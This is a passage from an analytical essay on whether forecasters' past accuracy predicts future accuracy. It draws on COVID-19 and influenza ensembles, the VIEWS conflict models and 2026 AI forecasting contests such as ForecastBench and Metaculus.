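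Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they lag behind them. Suppose 1% of people with reported infections die, always three weeks after the report, and a state has just reported 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 cases in successive weeks. Deaths over the next three weeks will then be 100, 200 and 400. A forecaster can predict this fourfold rise without predicting any new infections. Forecasting cases over the same three weeks requires predicting infections that mostly haven't happened yet, and there is no similarly reliable early signal for them.

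The calculation depends on the share of reported cases that end in death. A milder variant would lower that share, and a switch to unreported home tests would raise it even if the disease stayed the same. The lag is also less useful for forecasts that extend beyond it.

Even the death forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes.

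A good record on a lagging outcome, such as deaths, mainly shows that a forecaster uses available information well. It is much weaker evidence that the forecaster can foresee the next wave. The lag also makes such forecasts less useful, because by the time deaths begin to rise, officials have lost weeks in which they could have slowed the spread.

### Did past accuracy help to choose forecasters?

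If track records are a good guide, an ensemble that gives more weight to models with better records should beat one that treats all models equally. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on the Hub's forecasts. Their trained ensemble took the ten models with the lowest errors over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

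exp(−*θ* × relative error),

where a relative error of 1 matches the baseline. They re-estimated *θ* every week from recent results. If *θ* is 0, all ten models count equally. If it is 5, a model with a relative error of 0.8 gets about seven times the weight of one with 1.2. They compared this with an untrained ensemble, which took the median of all the models' forecasts and ignored their records.

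While the researchers were developing their methods, up to April 2021, training, which chose forecasters by their past accuracy, improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. They then fixed the method and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved the death forecasts, but it made the case forecasts worse, despite its good record during development.

The trained ensemble for cases did well while LNQ-ens1 took part. After that team left, much of the ensemble's weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The ensemble had increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as the model's accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened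 with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave.

Karlen-pypm was one of the most consistently accurate models for deaths, but its record on a closely related outcome was erratic over the same months. The Hub switched to a trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021.

Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week. The best weights were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even knowing last week's exactly would have helped little in choosing this week's.

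In Europe, Sherratt and colleagues found that weighting models by past performance mattered less than combining their forecasts with a median instead of a mean. If five models forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 5,000 cases, the mean is 1,081 but the median is 105. The median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, even when nobody knows beforehand which model will go wrong.

The median is no help when most models go wrong together. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of different COVID-19 case models, many of which used similar methods and the same data. If *N* equally accurate, unbiased models have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

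√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

If 28 equally accurate models have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by 22% compared with a single model. Averaging two equally accurate models with independent errors would reduce it by 29%. Agreement among dozens of epidemic models is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

Dudley and Eisenberg point out that the ensemble for COVID-19 deaths was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, which people could identify only afterwards. The ensemble rarely made the best forecast for any particular place and week, but it was the only model that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

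### Evidence from influenza seasons

Influenza returns every winter, so choosing models by past accuracy should work better for it. In the CDC's FluSight challenge, teams forecast hospital admissions. According to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, three of the five best models in 2022–23 were again among the five best in 2023–24. If the rankings of the roughly 27 models were random, we would expect only about one to repeat. Past accuracy therefore seems to help predict later accuracy here, although two of the three were ensembles, including the CDC's own.

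A poor record can also become out of date. The Influpaint model ranked 24th of 27 on its absolute score in 2023–24 but was among the top models the next season, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Its developers had improved the method and the training data between the two seasons, so the earlier rank applied only to the older version.

In the 2024–25 season, admissions peaked in February at over 50,000 a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that in the first five weeks JHUAPL-DMD beat CMU-TimeSeries, historically one of the best models. This is weak evidence that the old ranking no longer held, since it covers only five weeks and comes from the winning model's developers.

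The FluSight ensemble has been more dependable. It ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth of 17 in 2022–23. In 2026 it also beat prediction markets. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared the two on 16 weekly questions about total influenza hospitalizations between January and May. The markets ranked at only the 17th percentile of FluSight submissions, and the best combination of the two gave the markets no weight at all. (The questions all concerned one season's running total, so they are far from 16 independent tests.)

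The CDC did not weight the models in its influenza ensemble by past accuracy, even when it had several seasons of records. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* that the agency used an untrained ensemble in all three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25.

### Average accuracy and turning points

All these rankings rely on averages, and most weeks in an epidemic resemble the week before. Officials most need a forecast when the next week will be different. Suppose a hospital has 200 beds for patients with a certain disease and can open more with a week's notice. Over the next 20 weeks, it receives 100 patients a week, except in two separate surge weeks when it receives 300. The table compares three forecasters, counting any forecast above 200 as a warning.

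| Forecaster | Error in ordinary weeks | Error in surge weeks | Average error | Surges with a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 100 | 0 | 200 | 20 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Says 125 in ordinary weeks and 250 in surges | 25 | 50 | 27.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Always says 300 | 200 | 0 | 180 | 2 of 2 | 18 |

A hospital that chose a forecaster by average error would pick the one who always predicts 100, and would run out of beds in both surges. Only the second forecaster, whose average error is higher, would be useful to the hospital.

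The COVID-19 case forecasts had a similar weakness. Lopez and colleagues found that confident predictions of a rise were most common for weeks when cases were peaking, and less common for weeks when cases were growing. Many models were extending the recent trend, so their warnings tended to come late and last too long.

Cramer and colleagues warn that evaluating models only at turning points can reward those that regularly predict extreme changes. For example, if only surges counted, a forecaster who always predicted a surge would get a perfect score. Evaluators can avoid this by counting every warning as well as every surge, so that false alarms lower the score. They still have to judge whether a warning was false or whether people avoided the surge by acting on it.

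The evidence is also limited when counted this way, because the 9.7 million case forecasts cover 73 weeks and only three large national waves. Even if a forecaster had given timely warning of all three, the earlier calculation for three breaks shows that this record couldn't rule out a 63% chance of missing the next wave.

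## Why can a conflict model score well and still miss the next war?

Most countries are at peace in any given month, and most ongoing wars continue into the next. A model that predicts no change will therefore usually be right. Governments and aid agencies most need a forecast when a war is about to start, but new wars are so rare that a model can miss every one and still score well.

### How the models work

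One of the leading public systems is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's project report *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use these forecasts but rarely tell the researchers how.

These conflict models make a separate forecast for each month in each country or grid square. The squares have sides of half a degree, about 55 km near the equator. The models usually predict the number of deaths that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program records in fighting involving at least one government. The program relies mostly on news reports, so it can miss violence that journalists cannot reach.

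Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, describe one such model. Its inputs come from a set of 123 variables on past violence, politics, the economy, population and the environment. The model first sorts every country-month into one of four states:

- peaceful, with no deaths this month or last month
- escalation, with deaths this month but not last month
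- war, with deaths in both months
- de-escalation, with deaths last month but not this month

It then estimates the probability of each move between states and the likely number of deaths in the two violent states. It simulates many possible paths to produce a probability for every death toll.

*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that past violence supplies up to 90% of the explanatory power in most conflict models, which makes it very hard to train them to recognise change. One reason other inputs contribute so much less, according to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), is that data on poverty or political institutions change slowly and often arrive late. They therefore help to show where the risk is high but not when fighting will begin.

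### The base-rate problem

Suppose 1,000 country-months contain 20 outbreaks of war. A forecaster who says "no change" every time is 98% accurate and catches none of them.

Now suppose a model issues 60 warnings, 12 of them correct. It gives 48 false alarms and misses 8 of the 20 outbreaks, so its accuracy is only 94.4%. Yet it catches most of the outbreaks, and the risk when it issues a warning is 20%, ten times the average.

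Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers puts the better forecaster only slightly ahead. Someone who always says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196. A model that assigns 20% to the 60 risky months and 0.85% to the rest scores 0.0175. That is only about 11% better, even though the model singles out more than half of all outbreaks.

### The score and the test period choose the winner

Researchers who forecast death tolls often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every number *x*, it compares the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths with what happened, squares the gap, and adds up the results:

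CRPS = Σ [P(deaths ≤ *x*) − *o*(*x*)]²,

where *o*(*x*) is 1 if the real toll was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain of peace gets a score equal to the number of deaths.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the score with two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths, while the second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120.

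| | Calm forecast | Alarmed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody dies | 1.0 | 30 |
| Score if 101 people die | 81.8 | 30 |
| Average if half the months are quiet | 41.4 | 30 |
| Average if 87% of the months are quiet | 11.5 | 30 |

Which forecast scores better depends on the share of violent months in the test period. The alarmed forecast scores better when half the months are violent. In the last row, which uses the real share of country-months without deaths (87%), the calm forecast scores much better.

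The same thing happens with real data. Hegre and colleagues scored several simple benchmarks on six past years, using only data up to the previous October. These are three of the country-level results:

| Benchmark | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| The last known month continues | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
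| Any of the last 12 known months may repeat | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 |

In 2019, the 12-month benchmark had an error 60% lower than a forecast of world peace. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and many people died in Ethiopia's civil war, its error was slightly higher than that forecast's. But it was still far ahead on a second score, which considers only the probability given to roughly the right number of deaths.

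The middle row shows how much a single year can matter. From 2018 to 2022, the last-month benchmark averaged 54, slightly better than the 57.5 for world peace. Adding 2023 raises its average to 158, while the average for world peace hardly changes. This is probably because the last known month was October 2022, just before a peace agreement ended the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. A model that assumes recent conditions will continue can miss the end of a war as badly as its beginning.

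### The VIEWS competitions

VIEWS has run two public competitions in which researchers submitted forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) introduces the first, in which 15 teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. The war in Tigray broke out in the second month of that period.

How well the entries did again depended on which score was used. In the country forecasts for October 2020, every entry had a lower squared error than the organisers' benchmark model. But a forecast of no change beat all the entries on a score that also penalised mistakes about the direction of change.

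The organisers have described the outcome in different ways. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) stress that the models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that combining them worked better than the average entry. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that a forecast of "no change" had beaten most of the models on common measures, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places.

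In the second competition, the 2023/24 challenge, teams had to forecast probabilities instead of single numbers. The organisers wanted to distinguish, for example, a 60% chance of one death from a 1% chance of 120 deaths. The expected number of deaths is small in both cases, at 0.6 and 1.2, but only the second includes a risk of serious violence. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and also produced forecasts for the six past years.

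The model that ranked first on past data did not rank first when forecasting events that had not yet happened. The table compares the country-level ranking for 2018–2023, reported by Randahl and Vegelius, with the standings PRIO published in February 2025.

| Forecast | Rank on 2018–2023, out of 20 | Rank on the true future, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts | 1 | below 3 |
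| Randahl and Vegelius's four-state model | 2 | 2 |
| The 12-month benchmark | 7 | 1 |
| Brandt's negative binomial model | 15 | 3 |

These standings covered only the first part of the forecast year, so luck may explain some of the changes. The four-state model kept its place, so the historical ranking had some value. But over that period, the historical winner did worse than a forecast that assumed the past 12 months would repeat.

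At grid level, Mittermaier and colleagues' models beat nearly all the benchmarks on past data. In February 2025, their forecasts of events that had not yet happened scored worse than the 12-month benchmark but better than the other teams' forecasts. The models later finished first among the contributions, but that ranking excludes the benchmarks.

The 12-month benchmark scored well even though it can't predict an outbreak of conflict in a peaceful country. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, the benchmark gives a 0% chance of any deaths in the coming year. One team submitted a more refined model based on the same idea, and Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint of the challenge article that it is "by definition unable to predict any changes in trends". Such forecasts can lead the rankings in a year when the biggest wars are continuing from earlier years.

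### Before the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The VIEWS grid forecasts issued from January 2022 could not have predicted it because they covered only Africa and the Middle East (*The geometry of conflict*, 2026).

The 12-month benchmark covers Ukraine. By design, its forecast for 2022 would have repeated the monthly death tolls from November 2020 to October 2021, when fighting in eastern Ukraine was at a low level, so it would have given no chance to losses on the scale of the invasion. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the world-peace benchmark's ten largest errors, and six of those nine were in 2022.

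The competing teams also produced forecasts for 2022 from data that ended in October 2021. But they built their models in 2023 and 2024, when they knew about the invasion, so a good score for that year would not show that they could have warned of it.

Human experts disagreed about whether Russia would invade. US officials warned of an invasion for weeks, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. French military intelligence had thought an invasion unlikely because Russia stood to lose so much. Everyone could see the troops at the border, and the historical record supported the French view, since states rarely try to conquer a neighbour. But the Americans had secret information about Russia's plans. They predicted the invasion correctly, though they overestimated how quickly Kyiv might fall.

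In late 2025, PRIO (2025) published a VIEWS forecast of the ten countries expected to have the most battle deaths in 2026, from Ukraine with 28,300 to Burkina Faso with 1,200. Iran was not among them. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

The model may still have assigned some probability to such a war, because the list ranks countries by their expected number of deaths. If a country had a 5% chance of a war with 10,000 deaths and would otherwise have none, its expected toll would be 500, too low for the list. A government would still want to know about that 5%. Judging the forecast fairly would require knowing the probability the model assigned to a major war in Iran, and even then a single war could not show whether that probability was right.

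### Why this domain is hard to certify

The deaths in conflict datasets come from only a few wars, even though six years of tests across about 190 countries contain nearly 14,000 country-months. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts conflict deaths in 77 countries between August 2024 and July 2025. The six worst-hit countries had about 120,000 deaths in total, more than half of them in Ukraine and Russia, which were fighting the same war. As with epidemic waves, the number of separate wars limits what a model's record can establish.

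A few wars can also dominate the score. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their main model's yearly CRPS had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the number of deaths that year, so the score mostly measured how violent the year was. In 2018 the model's error was 10% lower than that of a forecast of no deaths, but in 2022 it was only about 1% lower. They also tried using past accuracy to choose between versions of their model for each region. One or two years of results were a poor guide because performance varied so much from year to year. Three years worked better, and five were not meaningfully better than three.

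Countries with long records of peace are a special problem. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, study histories that contain only one state. A simple model estimates the chance of leaving peace by dividing the number of past departures by the number of peaceful months. If a country has been at peace for 30 years, that gives

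0 / 360 = 0,

so the model is certain that peace will last. But by the earlier calculation for systems that survive breaks, 30 peaceful years can't rule out an annual risk of up to about 9.5%, even if the risk is the same and independent each year.

Basarkar and colleagues also build ranges of possible futures by reordering parts of a country's history. The usual guarantee for such ranges requires exchangeable cases, but the months in a conflict history are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before. They use a weaker condition, that two histories are equally likely if they begin in the same state and contain the same moves between states. This still assumes that the probabilities of those moves stay fixed. And if a country has known only peace, reordering its history produces the same peaceful history.

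Secrecy makes forecasting harder still. Unlike a virus, an attacker often gains from surprise and so has a reason to conceal the plans a forecaster needs to know. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some conflict may look random only because researchers lack data on the motives of the main actors. More public data would not necessarily fill that gap for either a statistical model or a language model. Sometimes the leader has not yet decided what to do, so there is no plan to discover.

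Changes in alliances and weapons can also make old data misleading. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, an attack on it became a potential war with the whole alliance, and no earlier data on Finland reflect that. Cheap drones have made it far more dangerous for soldiers to move near the front in Ukraine, so death tolls from earlier wars may be a poor guide to how many people the next one will kill. Both are concept shifts, because the same border dispute or number of troops can now lead to a different outcome.

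### How much of the risk is forecastable?

Defenders of these models can reply that most of the risk lies in places already at war. Vesco and colleagues note that conflicts tend to recur and to cluster in space, and that models that capture this do particularly well even with few inputs. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) attributes the success of simple history-based models to the inertia of conflict. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) had already found that a model based only on past conflicts between states predicted new ones better than models with additional variables.

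This is a good reply for many purposes. An aid agency deciding where to store food benefits from knowing that an existing war will probably continue, even if it can't foresee a new one. The sophisticated models may also improve on simply assuming that current levels of violence will persist. When Mittermaier and colleagues looked only at countries and years with some violence, their main model had a better average rank than every benchmark on all three of the challenge's scores.

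PRIO says that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Those results should be compared with the previous year's list, which might have done nearly as well. It is also harder to predict how deadly a continuing war will be than whether it will continue. The forecast of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine in 2026 was less than half the 59,600 already recorded there in 2025, partly because the model allowed for the chance that the war would end. For Sudan, the 2026 forecast more than doubled in a single month.

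The usefulness of predicting that past violence will continue depends on the decision. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a scheme to release money early when conflict threatens food supplies, and the partners want to build the forecasts into its decisions automatically. Such a scheme could save weeks in a country already at war, but in a country with no recent violence, a model that relies mainly on past deaths may not trigger a payment until people have begun to die.

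## What does the 2026 record of AI forecasters establish?

The VIEWS models forecast only conflict deaths, but AI forecasters built on language models can answer almost any question about the future. In 2026, some of them matched top human forecasters in live contests, where nobody could know the answers in advance.

### How the systems work

The best systems usually combine ordinary language models, from companies such as OpenAI, with a program called a scaffold that leads them through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the scaffold built by the company Cassi AI. This scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, generates search queries, collects recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts,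 and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is research. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), he estimates that a language model can do a week of human research and analysis in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board. But such systems are sometimes overconfident, and they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

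Many developers also recalibrate the final probability. If a system has been too cautious in the past, they push its forecasts away from 50%. The simplest method is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a 70% forecast becomes 78% and a 90% forecast becomes 96%. Developers estimate the constant from old questions, so the correction helps only if the system is still too cautious on new ones. If conditions change and the system becomes overconfident, the correction could make its forecasts worse.

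The forecasting site Metaculus runs dozens of its own simple bots with the same prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Following this advice tends to raise average scores, since the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament was no. But a forecaster who follows it, like a conflict model that repeats the past 12 months, may miss sudden changes.

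### Level with top human forecasters

The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems forecast future events. Half of a system's score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from data series on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The other half comes from market questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

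In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The test could miss a small difference, so this result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

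Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for an AI. The institute considers these questions the better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events. It cautioned that the results are more consistent with the system equaling the superforecasters than with it beating them, since the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

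On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. The institute expects these rankings to stay much the same, but earlier ones changed as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March and that three had dropped below them by mid-April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI.

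Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. If the answer to a question is yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros say 80% and the bots say 70%, the bots score about −13. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
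|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less, although the interval includes leads of several percent for either group.

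These contests are probably the best evidence that AI forecasters have caught up. The events had not happened yet, so the answers could not leak, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In the spring, it also chose the bot team based on its members' scores on 198 questions, then compared the team with the Pros on 99 others. This kept the luck that helped some bots qualify from counting towards the team's result.

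A single bot performs worse than a team of bots. Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.5 against the Pros in the spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which hundreds of people and AIs compete over about four months. On 5 September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reported. No AI had won before. In July, Metaculus's own forecasters had put the chance of an AI win at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and de Neufville likens the results to exhibition matches.

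### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems of 2026 answered different questions. There were 39 superforecasters, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions they forecast had resolved.

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. For the superforecasters this gives

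0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173,

and for Cassi it gives −0.0220. Both were more accurate than the market, and Cassi was ahead by slightly more.

This comparison assumes that a given lead over the market was equally hard to achieve in 2024 and 2026. Cassi's lead is more impressive than it looks if AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, and less impressive if markets make more obvious mistakes on the newer questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusual mix of easy and hard questions, and correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006. But the institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

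Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 out of 100, although their forecasts had not changed. The formula also depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far, which had risen. Cassi's August score of 76.6 was higher than the superforecasters' August score but lower than their April score.

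Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The firm cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. The 2024 baseline therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment also says it has not found that language models match superforecasters in its client work, though it says the sample is small.

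A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark puts AI at a disadvantage by comparing one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Part of Good Judgment's objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, because the Pros there could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that Pros led "by a large margin". They did in most earlier seasons, but not in spring or summer 2026.

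The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. It does not seem to have published results by early December.

### Forecasts that follow the market

ForecastBench's market questions include a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a forecaster can get a respectable score by copying that price. The superforecasters also saw such prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

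Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the price they could have copied. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing better, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

Dominus argues that omitting the correction for these two is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the institute's benchmark since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention by ranking first on the same leaderboard, probably on many of the same questions.

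Some models clearly do copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the price:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 |
| Institute's basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's basic models with the price | 68.1 |
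| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models were barely better than a coin toss without the market price, and did worse than the price when they had it. Cassi scored higher than even the newest price would have, so its system seems to add something, though the lead is small enough that luck could explain part of it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, estimates that leading language models added close to nothing to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models did no better.

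Using market prices is sensible because they reflect what many informed people think. But when market prices are wrong about something new, a system that relies on them will be wrong too. Its past scores mostly show how accurate the market was, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would forecast without a good price to follow.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which have a very active market. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran a backtest on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with precautions against leaked answers. The AI did about as well as the market, and in its explanations it listed market prices among its main sources. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, according to Good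 Judgment. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%.

This is weak evidence that human judgment is better. The Federal Reserve normally holds eight rate meetings a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions. When the cut came, a forecast of 100% gave a Brier score of 0, 92% gave 0.006 and 88% gave 0.014. All three scores are excellent, and a single cut cannot show that certainty was justified. Good Judgment also chose which of its own successes to describe.

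### What the questions leave out

Some earlier claims that AIs had matched human forecasters relied on backtests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways answers leak into such tests. They searched for "jan 6" on a search engine, limited to pages from before 2020, and got pages about US politics, although the date became famous only when a crowd stormed the Capitol in 2021.

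The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and an evaluator in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.

Live contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid these leaks, but leaks can still affect how developers build their systems. Several startups test changes to their AIs by rerunning the AIs on past questions with snapshots of old data. If answers leak into the snapshots, the developers may keep changes that only help the AI find those answers.

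Even without leaks, a benchmark's questions may differ from the ones people need answered. Paleka and colleagues point out that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench set came from a single database of armed conflict. These questions followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. Someone can do well on many of them by assuming that recent patterns will continue, for the same reasons that simple conflict models are hard to beat. The institute now uses equal numbers of dataset and market questions, but Good Judgment complains that some market questions resemble the dataset questions. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

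Many of the other questions are nearly settled. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, whereas most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

As in the earlier example of outbreaks of war, average Brier scores give little credit for foreseeing rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special insight into the others:

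(0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125.

Another knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but improves on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15:

(0.0475 + 0.15) / 2 ≈ 0.099.

The second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first would have warned of every war or market crash among the rare events.

The answers to many questions may also depend on the same event, which rewards gambling. Suppose the winner of an evenly matched election will decide the answer to every question in a contest. A forecaster who honestly says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who bets on one candidate, by giving 90% to everything that would follow from that candidate's victory, scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The gambler's average score, 0.41, is much worse, but the gambler has an even chance of finishing far ahead of the honest forecaster. If many entrants bet on each candidate, one of them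 will probably win the contest. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

They claim only that these problems make the AIs' scores hard to trust, not that fixing the problems would lower the scores. Their paper predates the live results of 2026, which removed some doubts about leaked answers but not those about the choice of questions.

Most of the evidence also concerns events a few weeks or months away. Metaculus scores its bots on questions that resolve within a season. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but few of the long ones have resolved. Human superforecasters have a longer record. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that they could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

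Short contests are also unlikely to include a regime change. If breaks happen once a decade on average, as assumed earlier, a four-month contest has about a 97% chance of containing none. The spring 2026 season was an exception in geopolitics, because the war with Iran began partway through it. One Metaculus question from that season was about the average US petrol price in April, which a war in the Gulf could easily affect. Comparing the bots' and Pros' scores before and after the war began would be more informative here than their season averages.

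### Do winners repeat?

If the rankings reflect lasting skill, the same forecasters should keep doing well. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup standings with those midway through the summer cup. Two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Another AI, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th.

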